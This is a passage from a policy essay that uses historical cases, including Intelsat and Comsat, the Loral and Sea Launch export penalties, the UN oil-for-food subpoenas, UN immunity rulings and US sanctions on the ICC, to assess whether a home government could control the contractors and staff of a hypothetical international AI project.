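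The US government had a say in how Comsat used this power. Under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, the president supervised the company's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies, and the company had to keep the State Department informed of its foreign negotiations. The State Department shared this work with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated Comsat, and with the president's telecommunications advisers. Before Intelsat's governing committee met, Comsat showed these agencies its planned positions, and they could instruct it to change them. The agencies did not always coordinate well. In the 1970s federal auditors recommended clarifying how the agencies instructed Comsat.

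The FCC had tried to slow Comsat down even before Intelsat existed. Richard Colino, who helped write the rules on Comsat's financing, recalled in an interview published by COMSAT History that the FCC did not want the company to order its first satellite, or to conclude the agreements creating Intelsat, until it had sold its stock. Colino thought this was a mistake. A home government can hold up an international project for purely domestic reasons, even when the foreign partners did nothing to cause the problem.

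The other members complained mainly that Comsat had a conflict of interest, because it was supposed to manage the system for all of them while taking instructions from one. American companies also won most of the contract money, and European governments wanted more of the work for their own industries. When Comsat recommended an American supplier, the other members could not easily tell whether it had chosen the best bid.

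Intelsat also lacked legal personality in this period, so Comsat signed contracts on behalf of all the members. One of the *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) defends this practice by arguing that almost every legal system recognizes agency, in which one party signs for others, and that the practice had already worked for tracking stations in Italy and Australia. This was reasonable legally, but it did not address the other members' worry about whose instructions Comsat followed.

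Between 1969 and 1971, the members negotiated new agreements, which took effect in 1973. Intelsat became an international organization with its own legal personality. Comsat lost its majority of the shares and votes but managed the system under a contract for six more years, until Intelsat's own executive staff took over.

The other members prevailed, but it took them about 15 years. The 1964 agreement helped them because it was temporary and called for a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, so they did not have to persuade the United States to reopen the subject. They also had some leverage because the United States wanted a single global system and the Europeans could in principle build a rival one. An AI project could also use an agreement that expires, but the agreement would need to expire much sooner. If the project's members had to wait even five years to replace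 their lab, the most important decisions might already have been made.

Comsat remained the American signatory under the new treaty and continued to take instructions from its government in that role. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* leaves relations between a signatory and the government that chose it to domestic law. The other members had dealt with Comsat's conflict of interest by giving the management job to someone else.

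MacAskill's Intelsat-style plan, with its American majority and hired lab, looks more like the Intelsat of 1964 than the Intelsat of 1979. The other founders might put up with that for the same reason the Europeans did: the Americans were well ahead and there was no better offer, though the founders would probably want to renegotiate later.

### The crash of Intelsat 708

By the 1990s Intelsat was an ordinary customer of American satellite makers. It hired Space Systems/Loral, a US company, to build a series of satellites for nearly $1 billion. It hired China Great Wall Industry Corporation, a Chinese state company, to launch some of them. The State Department gave Loral licenses in 1992 and 1993 so that one of these satellites, Intelsat 708, could fly on a Chinese rocket.

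On February 15, 1996, the rocket tipped over as it left the pad and crashed into a hillside 22 seconds later. The crash destroyed the satellite and a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates were as high as 100.

Intelsat canceled its remaining Chinese launches the next month, so the independent review that followed was done for Great Wall. Great Wall had blamed the crash on a broken wire in the rocket's guidance unit, but insurers would not cover further launches without such a review. Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair it. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, from its American competitor Hughes and from Daimler-Benz Aerospace in Germany, along with retired experts from other organizations. Loral had its own reason to hurry, since it needed to decide by May 10 whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket.

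The committee met in California and then in Beijing. It doubted the Chinese explanation, and its report of about 200 pages suggested two other places where the fault might lie. Loral faxed the main report to Great Wall on May 10, though nobody had asked the US government for permission. Loral knew from the start that its licenses covered the launch but not an investigation of its failure.

The government found out when a Pentagon export analyst read an article in the trade magazine *Space News* that mentioned the report, and called Loral's Washington office. The next day officials told the company to halt the work. The State Department then sent a letter, and the committee canceled its third round of meetings.

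By then Great Wall had the report. Its engineers tested all three possible faults, dropped their original theory and found the real cause in one of the places the committee had suggested. The Defense Department concluded that the review had very likely led them to the cause, and that the same knowledge could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Loral said any harm to American interests appeared minimal. In 1998 an interagency group, more cautious than the Defense Department, thought the report might have helped China find the fault sooner. It worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure.

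That concern would apply to an AI lab too. Much of what an experienced lab could teach a project's engineers is how to work out why a training run has gone wrong, and officials could not take back that knowledge once the engineers had it.

The penalties came years later. In a consent agreement of January 2002 with the U.S. Department of State, Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges but accepted a $20 million penalty. It would pay $14 million to the department over seven years and put the other $6 million toward better compliance, with credit for $2 million it had already spent. It also had to:

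- appoint an outside compliance official for two years, followed by an employee for another two
- give that official full access to the relevant staff, records and facilities
- let the department audit its sites at short notice for four years.

Loral also accepted in the agreement that the arms rules cover "defense services" to foreigners even if all the information is public and the hardware is foreign. An American lab that helped a project repair a military system could therefore need a license even if the project had built the system itself and the lab had revealed no secrets.

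The fine was only about 2% of the value of Loral's Intelsat contract, so the export restrictions probably hurt the company more. From December 1998 the department had not let the company send any item on the US Munitions List to China. The settlement removed one objection to two pending satellite exports but did not guarantee approval of either.

Hughes settled next. In March 2003, it and Boeing Satellite Systems agreed to a $32 million penalty to settle 123 charges, according to SpaceNews. The charges involved the 1996 review and an earlier launch failure in January 1995. Boeing didn't buy the satellite business from Hughes until 2000, but still contributed $5 million of the $20 million cash portion, according to Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003). Anyone who bought a contractor lab might likewise take on liability for its export violations.

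The affair also led Congress in 1998 to move the licensing of satellite exports back to the State Department, which treated them as arms exports from March 1999. Advice that Intelsat had not requested thus led to stricter rules for its other American suppliers, which had no part in the affair.

### Sea Launch

Sea Launch was a private company that planned to launch satellites from a converted oil rig in the Pacific. No government was its client. According to Boeing's *State Department Reinstates Sea Launch License* (1998), Boeing owned 40% of the company, RSC Energia of Moscow 25%, Kvaerner Maritime of Oslo 20%, and two Ukrainian organizations that built the first two stages of the rocket 15%. Boeing was also the main contractor, in charge of integrating and managing the program.

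The State Department allowed Boeing to share technical information with its partners under certain conditions, and in 1998 Boeing admitted to the department that it had not always followed them. Congressional sources said Boeing had shared information without a State Department representative present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing to Pay $10-Million Sea Launch Fine* (1998). A Boeing spokesman said the material was not classified and that the company had "underestimated the technical complexity of licensing issues" (CBS News' *Boeing Rocket Project Suspended*).

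On July 27 the department suspended the license without a public announcement. About 40 Russian and Ukrainian engineers left the project's headquarters in Long Beach, California. Furniss reported at the time that the government still allowed some work but would not approve a launch until it finished investigating. Meanwhile, the launch platform and its control ship continued toward California.

The partners wanted to launch in early 1999, and Boeing needed its license back to do that. The company cooperated and settled within about two months for $10 million, then the largest penalty under the Arms Export Control Act. It would pay $7.5 million to the government and spend the rest on a computer system that let the State and Defense departments monitor where sensitive technical information was and which partners had received it. Boeing regained its license on September 30, and the first rocket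 flew the following March, on schedule.

A State Department official counted 207 violations by Boeing and said none had damaged national security. The government could still have barred the company from Sea Launch and from all future export licenses. A contractor that breaks the terms of its license may therefore put its client's project at risk even when the breach does no harm.

Little of the technology was American. The rocket was a modified Soviet design, with Ukrainian lower stages and a Russian upper stage. But Boeing had to talk to all the partners to fit the parts together, and the US government could regulate what Boeing told them. A lab that only integrated and trained a model, using its partners' data and computers, would give its home government similar power over the whole project.

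The case also covered technology shared with partners from allied countries. The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) lists Norwegian and German partners among those with whom Boeing had shared technology without a license, although reports from 1998 mostly mention the Russians and Ukrainians.

Sea Launch is in some ways an encouraging precedent. A company with Russian and Ukrainian owners worked under American arms controls, broke the rules many times and still launched its first rocket on schedule. A client that its home government basically approves of can probably survive a suspension like this if it can withstand a two-month delay, though it would have to accept closer monitoring afterward. Boeing's document system, Loral's audits and Anthropic's June 2026 commitments all let the government see more of what happened inside the company than it could before the dispute.

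### The UN's oil-for-food contractors

From 1996 to 2003, the oil-for-food program let Iraq, which was under UN sanctions, sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. The UN hired companies to handle the money and check the shipments. By 2004 there were widespread allegations that Saddam Hussein's government had made billions from surcharges, kickbacks and smuggling. The UN appointed Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to lead an inquiry, and several congressional committees began their own.

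The main contractors were European, so the United States was not their home state. The bank, BNP Paribas, was French, and Saybolt, which inspected oil shipments, was Dutch. Lloyd's Register, a British firm, checked imported goods until Cotecna, a Swiss firm, replaced it. Congress could still put pressure on some of these contractors through their American business. BNP Paribas, for example, had a substantial trade-finance operation in New York.

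The UN wanted to control access to the contractors' files, and its contracts gave it good grounds to do so. On April 2, 2004, Sevan (2004), as head of the program, reminded Cotecna that all documents it had compiled or received under its contract "shall be the property of the United Nations". Cotecna had to keep them confidential and deliver them only to authorized UN officials. Twelve days later, Saybolt received a letter instructing it to send any further requests for documents to the UN, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Volcker excuse* (2004), an editorial that accused Sevan's office of obstruction. Fox News reported that Cotecna wrote to ask for permission to cooperate with investigators.

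Congress used what Representative Christopher Shays called "friendly" subpoenas to get records from UN contractors. In the House Committee on Government Reform's *The U.N. Oil for Food Program* (2005), Shays explains that the companies were willing to help but felt unable to until a subpoena overrode their contractual promises to the UN. They then handed over thousands of pages and gigabytes of data, and his subcommittee published some of the documents.

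The Senate's investigators were just as successful. By mid-November 2004, they had issued 8 subpoenas and received over a million pages of evidence from all their sources, according to the *Opening Statement of Senator Norm Coleman* (2004). Some documents came from abroad. *The United Nations' Management and Oversight of the Oil-for-Food Program* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2005) includes among its exhibits a letter that Cotecna produced twice, once from its files in Geneva and once from those in Lagos.

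Congress would have had trouble enforcing a subpoena against a Swiss company's files in Nigeria. Cotecna probably cooperated mainly to protect its reputation. It had employed the son of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and faced questions about how it had won its contract. A contractor may be glad to receive a government's demand, even if its client expects it to resist. An AI lab accused of helping foreigners steal secrets would also have a strong reason to open its files, whatever it had promised the project.

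The UN had more success with Lloyd's Register. *Senators accuse Annan of impeding investigation* (Miller, 2004) reports that the UN told the company in a letter of August 31, 2004, that "under no circumstances" could it give documents to the Senate. Senators from both parties complained that the UN released internal records only when this suited it. According to The New York Sun's *Oil Probe Chief*, Volcker declined to guarantee that the senators would get the Lloyd's Register papers, but he expected the inquiry to release nearly all relevant documents after its final report.

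The UN also kept control of most of its own files and staff. The State Department asked Volcker for UN documents, but he declined. Senators asked to interview 11 senior officials, but the UN would not let its officials testify and offered briefings instead (JURIST's *UN continues ban on testifying before US Congress* (2005)). By February 2005 the UN had published 58 internal audit reports but had otherwise given the Senate subcommittee no access to its staff or documents.

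This is the most useful comparison in any of the four cases, because the same investigators sought similar information from the UN and its contractors at the same time. They got a great deal from the contractors and very little from the UN. The comparison is imperfect because several contractors wanted to talk and the UN did not. Still, it suggests that a project's information is more likely to stay secret if it is held by the project's own staff rather than by contractors.

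### Robert Parton's boxes

Robert Parton, an American investigator for the UN inquiry, resigned in April 2005 because he thought it had been too easy on Annan. He took about 16,000 pages of the inquiry's documents with him and gave them to Congress.

Parton had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the UN had given him immunity as an "expert on mission", which it said would have shielded him from a congressional order. But he handed over the papers when the House International Relations Committee subpoenaed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Oil-for-Food Inquiry Papers* reported that the subpoena barred him from informing the UN, and suggested that the UN had little recourse against an American who complied.

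On May 9 the UN asked a federal court in Washington to stop Parton from disclosing more. The court issued an order, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Granting the Plaintiff's Emergency Motion* (2005) shows that Parton had agreed to it, that the judge made no finding about whether the UN was entitled to it, and that it did not apply to members of Congress or their staff acting officially. The committees agreed only to keep negotiating for ten days before enforcing their subpoenas. Opinio Juris' *Volcker Commission Wins TRO Quashing U.S. Congressional Subpoenas* (2005) made this sound like a bigger legal victory than it was, though it warned that the law was less clear than it seemed.

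The UN did not know exactly what Parton had taken. It told the court that it might have to warn confidential informants, some of them in a very dangerous part of the world, that their names could come out. Parton's lawyers replied that the papers endangered nobody and that the committee would protect sensitive information. On May 16 Judge Ricardo Urbina ordered Parton to let the UN inspect and copy everything. He reasoned that the UN was in the best position to reassure its own sources and needed to examine the papers thoroughly to do that.

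By June, the court had extended the restraining order four times while the parties negotiated, according to JURIST's *Judge extends TRO on release of taken Oil-for-Food inquiry documents* (2005). They settled in September, agreeing that Congress would keep the papers until it finished its investigations and then return them, Parton would give interviews to three committees, and the UN would drop its claim that he had broken his confidentiality agreement (JURIST's *Congress retaining UN Oil-for-Food documents for own investigations* (2005)).

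Congress had essentially won, since it had read the papers and would hear from the witness. The UN got a chance to warn its sources and a promise that it would get the papers back. No court decided whether the UN's immunity could defeat a congressional subpoena.

Because of Parton's case, a project could take only limited reassurance from the UN's success with its other staff. Immunity can help employees who want to refuse a government's demand, but it does much less to stop those who agree with the government. A project with American engineers would always employ some people who trusted Washington more than they trusted the project. If the material were model weights rather than paper, one such person could hand over the whole model.

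### Projects that had less trouble

Home governments often let contractors do their work. The State Department licensed the launch of Intelsat 708 in China without a well-known dispute, and other American-built Intelsat satellites flew on European rockets. Sea Launch kept launching satellites for years after Boeing's suspension.

Companies also sometimes persuade the government to change a rule. Boeing later argued with the State Department over the QRS-11, a small sensor that was on the list of military items but was also used in commercial jets. According to The Seattle Times, the department accepted a settlement close to Boeing's position, under which the sensor stayed on the list but counted as a civilian item once it was part of a jet's flight equipment. Boeing still paid $15 million, partly because it had ignored the department during the dispute. A lab that thinks an export rule is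 wrong would do better to challenge it before shipping anything.

It is hard to say how often home governments interfere, because a granted license rarely makes the news, while a suspension or a lawsuit leaves a record in hearings, settlements and court orders. The 1982 pipeline dispute and the more recent one over Microsoft's services to the International Criminal Court are easy to find for this reason. Nobody seems to have counted the international projects whose contractors got every license they asked for, and there may be hundreds.

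The four cases also differ from the invented example in three ways. All four involved the American government, so they are weak evidence of how China or France would behave. In two of them, that government worried about rocket technology reaching China, Russia or Ukraine, and it might worry less about a project made up of allies. It also did not want to end Intelsat or Sea Launch, whereas the government in the example objects to the handover itself.

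No American company in the four cases openly defied its government for the sake of an international client. Loral and Boeing broke the rules, but both stopped when officials told them to. This pattern is harder to explain by which cases became famous, because a refusal would have attracted enormous attention. If refusals had been common, there should be well-known examples. Dresser France did defy Washington in 1982, but on French government orders.

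## Would an international organization with its own immune staff be out of reach?

An organization that employed its own researchers would be harder for a home government to reach than a hired lab, because the government would have no company to order. The staff could also claim immunity for their official work, even against their own country. But this immunity mostly protects them from courts and prosecutors. A government could still refuse an engineer a travel permit or freeze their bank account, and governments have done both to people working for international bodies.

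Suppose the ten states in the invented example give up on the lab and hire its 1,000 technical staff directly. The staff move to Switzerland and Norway and become officials of the project. Of the 700 who were not foreign persons, most are American citizens, so the United States is still the home state of perhaps two-thirds of the workforce.

### What the immunity covers

The usual template is the United Nations (1946) convention on its own privileges and immunities. Under section 18, UN officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write or do "in their official capacity". If the project's staff had the same protection, a member state's courts could not try an engineer for training a model on the project's instructions, and nobody could sue the engineer over it. The courts could still hear cases about drunk driving or private fraud.

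Section 18 does not specifically protect ordinary officials from arrest. Section 22 does protect "experts on missions", who do a particular job for the UN without being its officials, and it also makes their papers inviolable. A consultant on a six-month mission is therefore better protected in this respect than a permanent employee. The secretary-general and the assistant secretaries-general have full diplomatic immunity under section 19. A project that copied these rules would protect its director more fully than its engineers.

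The immunity belongs to the organization, not to the employee. Under section 20, the secretary-general has "the right and the duty" to waive an official's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. An engineer could therefore lose this protection if the project's director decided not to fight a powerful member.

Article 100 of the UN Charter covers government pressure on staff, not lawsuits. UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. An American engineer with a similar duty would have good reason to refuse if the US government asked for a copy of the weights. But the article sets no penalty for a government that asks anyway, and an engineer who wanted to help would be unlikely to report the request.

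### Whether it binds the employee's own government

A government might accept that it can't prosecute foreigners for their work at an international organization but still expect to control its own citizens. Romania took roughly this position in the 1980s.

In 1985 a UN human rights body asked one of its members, a Romanian named Dumitru Mazilu, to write a report on human rights and young people. He missed the 1987 meeting where he was due to present it, and Romania said he had suffered a heart attack. Mazilu managed to tell the UN that he was willing to come to Geneva but that the authorities would not give him a travel permit. The opinion of the International Court of Justice (1989) recounts his complaints that he and his family were under strong pressure and that a foreign ministry commission had asked him to give up the report "voluntarily". The UN's office in Bucharest could not find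 him. When the UN asked to send someone to see him, a Romanian diplomat refused, calling the case an internal matter between a citizen and his government.

The UN asked the World Court whether section 22 applied to Mazilu. Romania argued that an expert's privileges begin only when the expert leaves on a trip for the UN, and that in the expert's own country they cover only activities connected with the mission.

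The judges unanimously disagreed. The International Court of Justice's summary, *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention on the Privileges* (1989), gives two reasons for applying the immunity against a person's own state. First, section 15 of the convention bars delegates from using their immunities against the country they represent, but the articles on officials and experts contain no such rule. This difference makes sense because delegates are supposed to follow a government's instructions, while officials are supposed to be independent of every government. Second, some states had filed reservations, which are formal exceptions to a treaty, to limit the immunities of their own nationals, and they would not have needed to if home states were already exempt.

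This is a strong legal answer for the project's American staff, but it did little to help Mazilu. The UN had asked only whether the convention applied, so the court did not decide whether Romania had broken it. Judge Shigeru Oda thought the court should have added that Mazilu was entitled to every facility Romania could provide for his work. The opinion was advisory, and a revolution overthrew the Romanian government a week later, so nobody found out whether it would have complied. By then Mazilu had got his report to Geneva through various channels, and the UN had circulated it in July 1989. His government had still delayed the report for about two years and kept him away from the people he was writing it for, and losing a chief engineer for that long would seriously harm an AI project.

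The immunity worked better in a later case. Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and UN expert, for defamation, seeking about $112 million in total over his comments to a magazine about the country's courts. The Malaysian courts let the cases proceed even though the UN secretary-general had certified that he was speaking as a UN expert. In 1999 the World Court held that he was immune and that Malaysia should have told its courts about the certificate. It also held that national courts may set aside such a finding by the secretary-general only for the most compelling reasons. Malaysia had agreed in advance to treat the court's opinion as decisive, and a Malaysian court dismissed a suit against him the following year.

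### How states have limited the immunity of their own nationals

Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces the reservations to the 1946 convention. They vary a good deal:

| State | What it has reserved |
|---|---|
| United States | Its citizens and permanent residents who work for the UN may have to pay tax and do national service |
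| South Korea, Thailand, Armenia, Nepal | Their nationals may have to do national service |
| Canada | Citizens who live in Canada may have to pay tax |
| Mexico | Its nationals have fewer privileges while working in Mexico, but keep their immunity for official acts |
| Venezuela | Its nationals cannot use the immunities of officials or experts against Venezuela |
| China, Russia | Neither is bound to take a dispute to the World Court or treat its opinion as decisive |

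The American reservation does not affect immunity for official acts, so the United States has accepted that it can't prosecute an American UN official for doing the job. It could still draft that official. The United States has had no draft since 1973, but a government that thought AI would decide a war might bring one back, and South Korea already conscripts young men.

If the project's treaty allowed reservations, a member could keep full authority over its own nationals, as Venezuela did. Most states have not done this for their nationals at the UN, who mostly write reports and run programs. A government might be more reluctant to give up authority over citizens who know how to build the most capable AI in the world.

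### What American law adds, and what it lets the president remove

An American court would look first at American law. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, codified in the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*, makes officers and employees immune from lawsuits and legal process over official acts within their functions, unless the organization waives the immunity. The act does not exclude American employees from this immunity, though they do not get the privileges it gives foreign staff on entering and leaving the United States.

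The protection's conditions give the executive branch a lot of control. An employee qualifies only if the secretary of state has accepted them, whether before or after the organization formally submits their name. The organization qualifies only if the United States takes part in it and the president has designated it. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may withdraw privileges from an organization or its employees in light of its functions, and may revoke the designation because of abuse "or for any other reason".

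Presidents do not seem to have used revocation as a punishment. The 11 former designations listed in the Code belonged to bodies that had closed or been replaced by a successor, such as the International Refugee Organization and the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. The bodies still on the list include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and ITER, the international fusion project in France. ITER is a fairly close model for a joint AI project, since several governments are building one very expensive machine with their own staff. The president could still remove an AI project from the list quickly.

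Immunity granted by treaty would be harder to undo. If the ten founders wrote the staff's immunity into the project's treaty, and the treaty had force in American courts, the president could not cancel that immunity by withdrawing the designation. Some treaty promises have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

### What *Jam v. IFC* removed

For decades, American courts mostly treated international organizations as immune from almost any lawsuit. The Supreme Court changed this in 2019, in a case about a power plant in India.

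The International Finance Corporation (IFC), an arm of the World Bank, lent $450 million in 2008 to help build a coal-fired plant in Gujarat. Its internal auditors later criticized its supervision of the project as inadequate. In 2015, farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington, alleging that the plant had polluted their air, land and water. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. That immunity was virtually absolute in 1945, but today people can sue foreign governments over some commercial activities.

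The justices held, seven to one, that an organization's immunity changes along with that of foreign governments, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the act provides only default rules, and that an organization's charter can grant more immunity, as the UN's and the International Monetary Fund's do. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, writing that this would not help many organizations because the United States had never ratified the treaties or passed the laws that would give them such immunity.

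Without a treaty granting it broader immunity, an AI project could face some lawsuits in the United States over its commercial activities. Courts call an activity commercial if it is the type of thing private parties do in trade, and renting computers or selling access to a model would almost certainly qualify. A cloud company in Virginia, for example, could sue the project over an unpaid bill. However, the decision in Jam v. International Finance Corporation did not change the separate immunity of employees or the International Organizations Immunities Act's protection of property and archives from search.

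The Indian plaintiffs never got a trial. In February 2020, the district court again found the IFC immune, this time under the new standard, and the D.C. Circuit (2021) upheld that result. EarthRights, which represented the plaintiffs, complains in *Budha Ismail Jam et al v IFC* that the IFC had approved the loan and taken all the relevant action in Washington, but the judges decided that the suit was really based on what had happened in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on April 25, 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

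### The objection that injured outsiders have no court

The Gujarat case is a mild example of what people dislike about immunity. People harmed by an organization can't sue it, because the rule that protects it from bullying by a single government also blocks their claims.

Section 29 of the 1946 convention requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, so that people it has harmed can seek a remedy even though it is immune from suit. But after its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people, the UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation and set up no tribunal to hear them. Some of the victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN had forfeited its immunity by ignoring section 29. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the UN was still immune.

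An AI project could do harm on a similar scale. If someone stole its model and used it to shut down hospitals, the patients' families might find that the organization, its director and its engineers were all immune. The ten parliaments that had to approve the treaty might therefore refuse to give the project UN-style immunity.

This objection is strongest against immunity from damages claims and much weaker against a rule that one member's prosecutors may not charge staff for carrying out the members' joint decisions. A treaty could include that rule without granting immunity from damages claims.

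### Loyalty checks on Americans at the UN

In January 1953, President Truman set up a program to investigate every American who worked for the UN or applied for a job there. This was the height of the American hunt for Communists, and the UN had its headquarters in New York.

The Office of the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 10422* (1953), which includes later amendments, sets out the procedure. The UN secretary-general sent each American's name to the State Department, and officials checked it against the files of the FBI and other agencies. If they found anything derogatory, the FBI investigated fully, and a loyalty board of US government employees could hold a hearing. The board decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government, and the State Department passed the board's opinion to the secretary-general.

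The order acknowledged that the secretary-general alone was responsible for choosing staff, and the board's opinions were only advisory. But a secretary-general who depended on American money had good reason to follow them. Trygve Lie, the first secretary-general, had already dismissed Americans who refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about communism. The UN's staff tribunal later awarded compensation to 11 of them. Members of Congress did not want the UN to pay, but the World Court held in 1954 that the General Assembly could not refuse.

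Other organizations could join the program by arrangement, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did. In the 1950s it covered more than 3,000 Americans.

The U.S. loyalty program lasted 33 years and ended because Americans challenged it under their own constitution. David Ozonoff, who had applied for work at the WHO, challenged the investigation, and the First Circuit (1984) held that parts of the order violated the First Amendment as applied to WHO applicants. Two years later, Troutman (1986) struck down the program in *Hinton v. Devine*, brought by another American, William Hinton. *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) quotes the judge's injunction, which barred the government from advising any international organization about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen". The government then dropped its appeal.

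The UN's immunity had very little to do with this outcome. The program did not arrest or sue anybody for official acts, so section 18 was mostly irrelevant, and the secretary-general had agreed to cooperate. Citizens of a country with weaker courts would have had no similar legal remedy.

An AI project would probably face a similar program, with stronger justification. Its members would want to know whether the people handling the weights were spies, and the home government usually has the best records on its own citizens. If the project let each home government veto hires from among its citizens, the United States could influence which Americans were hired without giving an instruction that broke a rule like Article 100. The two rulings might stop the U.S. government from using political beliefs as the test, but courts would probably be more willing to accept ordinary security vetting for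 a job with access to dangerous technology.

### China's detention of Interpol's president

Meng Hongwei became president of Interpol, the international police organization, in 2016 while remaining a vice minister of public security in China. In late September 2018 he flew to China from Lyon, where Interpol has its headquarters, and disappeared. His wife, Grace Meng, reported him missing to the French police.

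On October 7 the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating Meng, and Interpol received his resignation, effective immediately. It accepted the resignation and elected a successor the following month. In January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced Meng to 13 and a half years in prison for taking bribes worth more than 14 million yuan, about $2 million. His wife has said the case was political. France gave her and the couple's children asylum.

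Meng was not a typical international official. The presidency of Interpol is unpaid and part-time, a secretary general runs the organization day to day, and Meng was a serving official of the government that arrested him. An engineer who had left all government jobs and lived in Oslo would be harder to detain. But Meng's case shows how easily a government can get around functional immunity. He was charged with bribery, which is not an official act, so immunity for official acts would not have covered it even if China had fully accepted that immunity. A government that wanted to stop an engineer's work could bring a tax or fraud charge, and the project would have to persuade others that the charge was a pretext.

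Meng's return home also mattered. The project could advise staff not to travel to a country in a dispute with it, but some would still go home to visit a sick parent.

### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and similar offenses. It is a treaty organization whose judges and staff have immunity. The United States, which is not a member, has put more sustained pressure on it than on any comparable body.

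In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that allowed sanctions on people who took part in the court's investigations of Americans or of certain allies. The first target was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, who is British. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 of the court's officials, including eight judges.

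None of the 11 was American, but the United States didn't need to be their home state to affect them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge living in the Netherlands, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had canceled his booking at a hotel in France. European banks had also become wary of him. Dutch law protects a judge of the court from legal process in the Netherlands, but it doesn't oblige a credit card company to keep the judge as a customer.

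The court's American employees had a different problem because the United States was their home state. The order forbids Americans to provide services to a sanctioned person, and willful violations carry the emergency act's criminal penalties. Khan ran the prosecution office, so an American lawyer who wrote him a memo as part of the job might commit a crime. According to the Associated Press, the court's American staff heard that they might be arrested if they went home, and several senior people left.

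Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor working on the court's cases from Darfur, sued in Washington in 2025. The Treasury reportedly then gave him a license to continue, which meant that an employee of an international organization was working with his home government's permission. In July 2025 federal judges in Maine and New York blocked the government from enforcing the order against four Americans who had advised or assisted the prosecutor's office from outside, ruling that it restricted their speech. An engineer could try the same argument, but training a model looks much less like speech than giving legal advice does.

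US sanctions did not stop the International Criminal Court from operating. In March 2025 it took custody of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, and in October it convicted a militia leader for crimes in Darfur. A court needs judges, lawyers, witnesses and a courtroom, and it can find nearly all of these outside the United States. A frontier AI project depends much more heavily on American suppliers.

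The project would have one important advantage over the ICC. The United States never promised to respect the immunity of the ICC's staff, but in the invented example it has joined the project and signed its treaty, so sanctions on the project's officials would break a promise to nine other governments. However, the United States could leave the project first. Under section 35 of the 1946 convention, a state's obligations last only as long as it remains a member of the UN. If the project's treaty copied this rule, its staff would lose their protection against the United States when it withdrew, which is when they would most need it.

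### What happened to the prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The story alarmed European governments, many of which rely on Microsoft's software.

Microsoft disputed part of it. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but Microsoft also said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Everybody agrees that Khan lost his email account. The dispute is about whether Microsoft cut him off or the court did so itself, perhaps to protect its other accounts. That question is less important for someone planning a project, because the court's immunity did not keep the prosecutor's email running in either version.

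The court then decided to reduce its dependence. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. Office software is about the easiest thing to replace, because several products handle email and documents well enough. But nobody outside the United States and its closest suppliers could have sold the court 100,000 frontier AI chips.

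### Whether export law still binds immune staff

People who are immune from legal process must still obey the law. An ambassador who speeds breaks the law, even though the police can't prosecute. An American engineer at the project who taught a Japanese colleague a controlled method learned in California might be breaking American export law, even if no American court could hear the case.

The best evidence of how the US government sees this question comes from nuclear energy. Under 10 CFR Part 810, Americans need authorization from the Energy Department to help with many kinds of civil nuclear work abroad. The rule treats Americans who work for the IAEA as within its scope, although the agency's staff are immune for their official acts. Section 810.6 gives them a general authorization if they are full-time employees, or if the State or Energy Department has sponsored or approved their work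 for the agency. That authorization excludes the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment, for which even an IAEA employee would need specific approval.

If immune staff were exempt from American law, they would not need an authorization. The rule's drafters evidently assumed that American staff were still bound by that law, and so gave them a broad permission. This is only the home government's view, and an international court might disagree, but the government's view would matter a great deal to an engineer deciding whether to share something.

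Congress took a similar position when the United States joined UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, in 1946. In a provision that is still in the U.S. Code, it recorded its understanding that UNESCO's constitution did not require anyone to disclose information if American law prohibited it. A Congress nervous about AI could attach the same sentence to its approval of the project's treaty, and the other members might not object to such familiar wording.

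The 1946 convention contains one exemption from export rules, in Section 7, which frees the United Nations from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" for articles that it imports or exports for its official use. A project with the same clause could argue that it may move its own servers from Switzerland to Norway without a license. The clause would help less with the original purchase, because the chip company is the one exporting from the United States. It is also doubtful that the drafters meant "articles" to include know-how.

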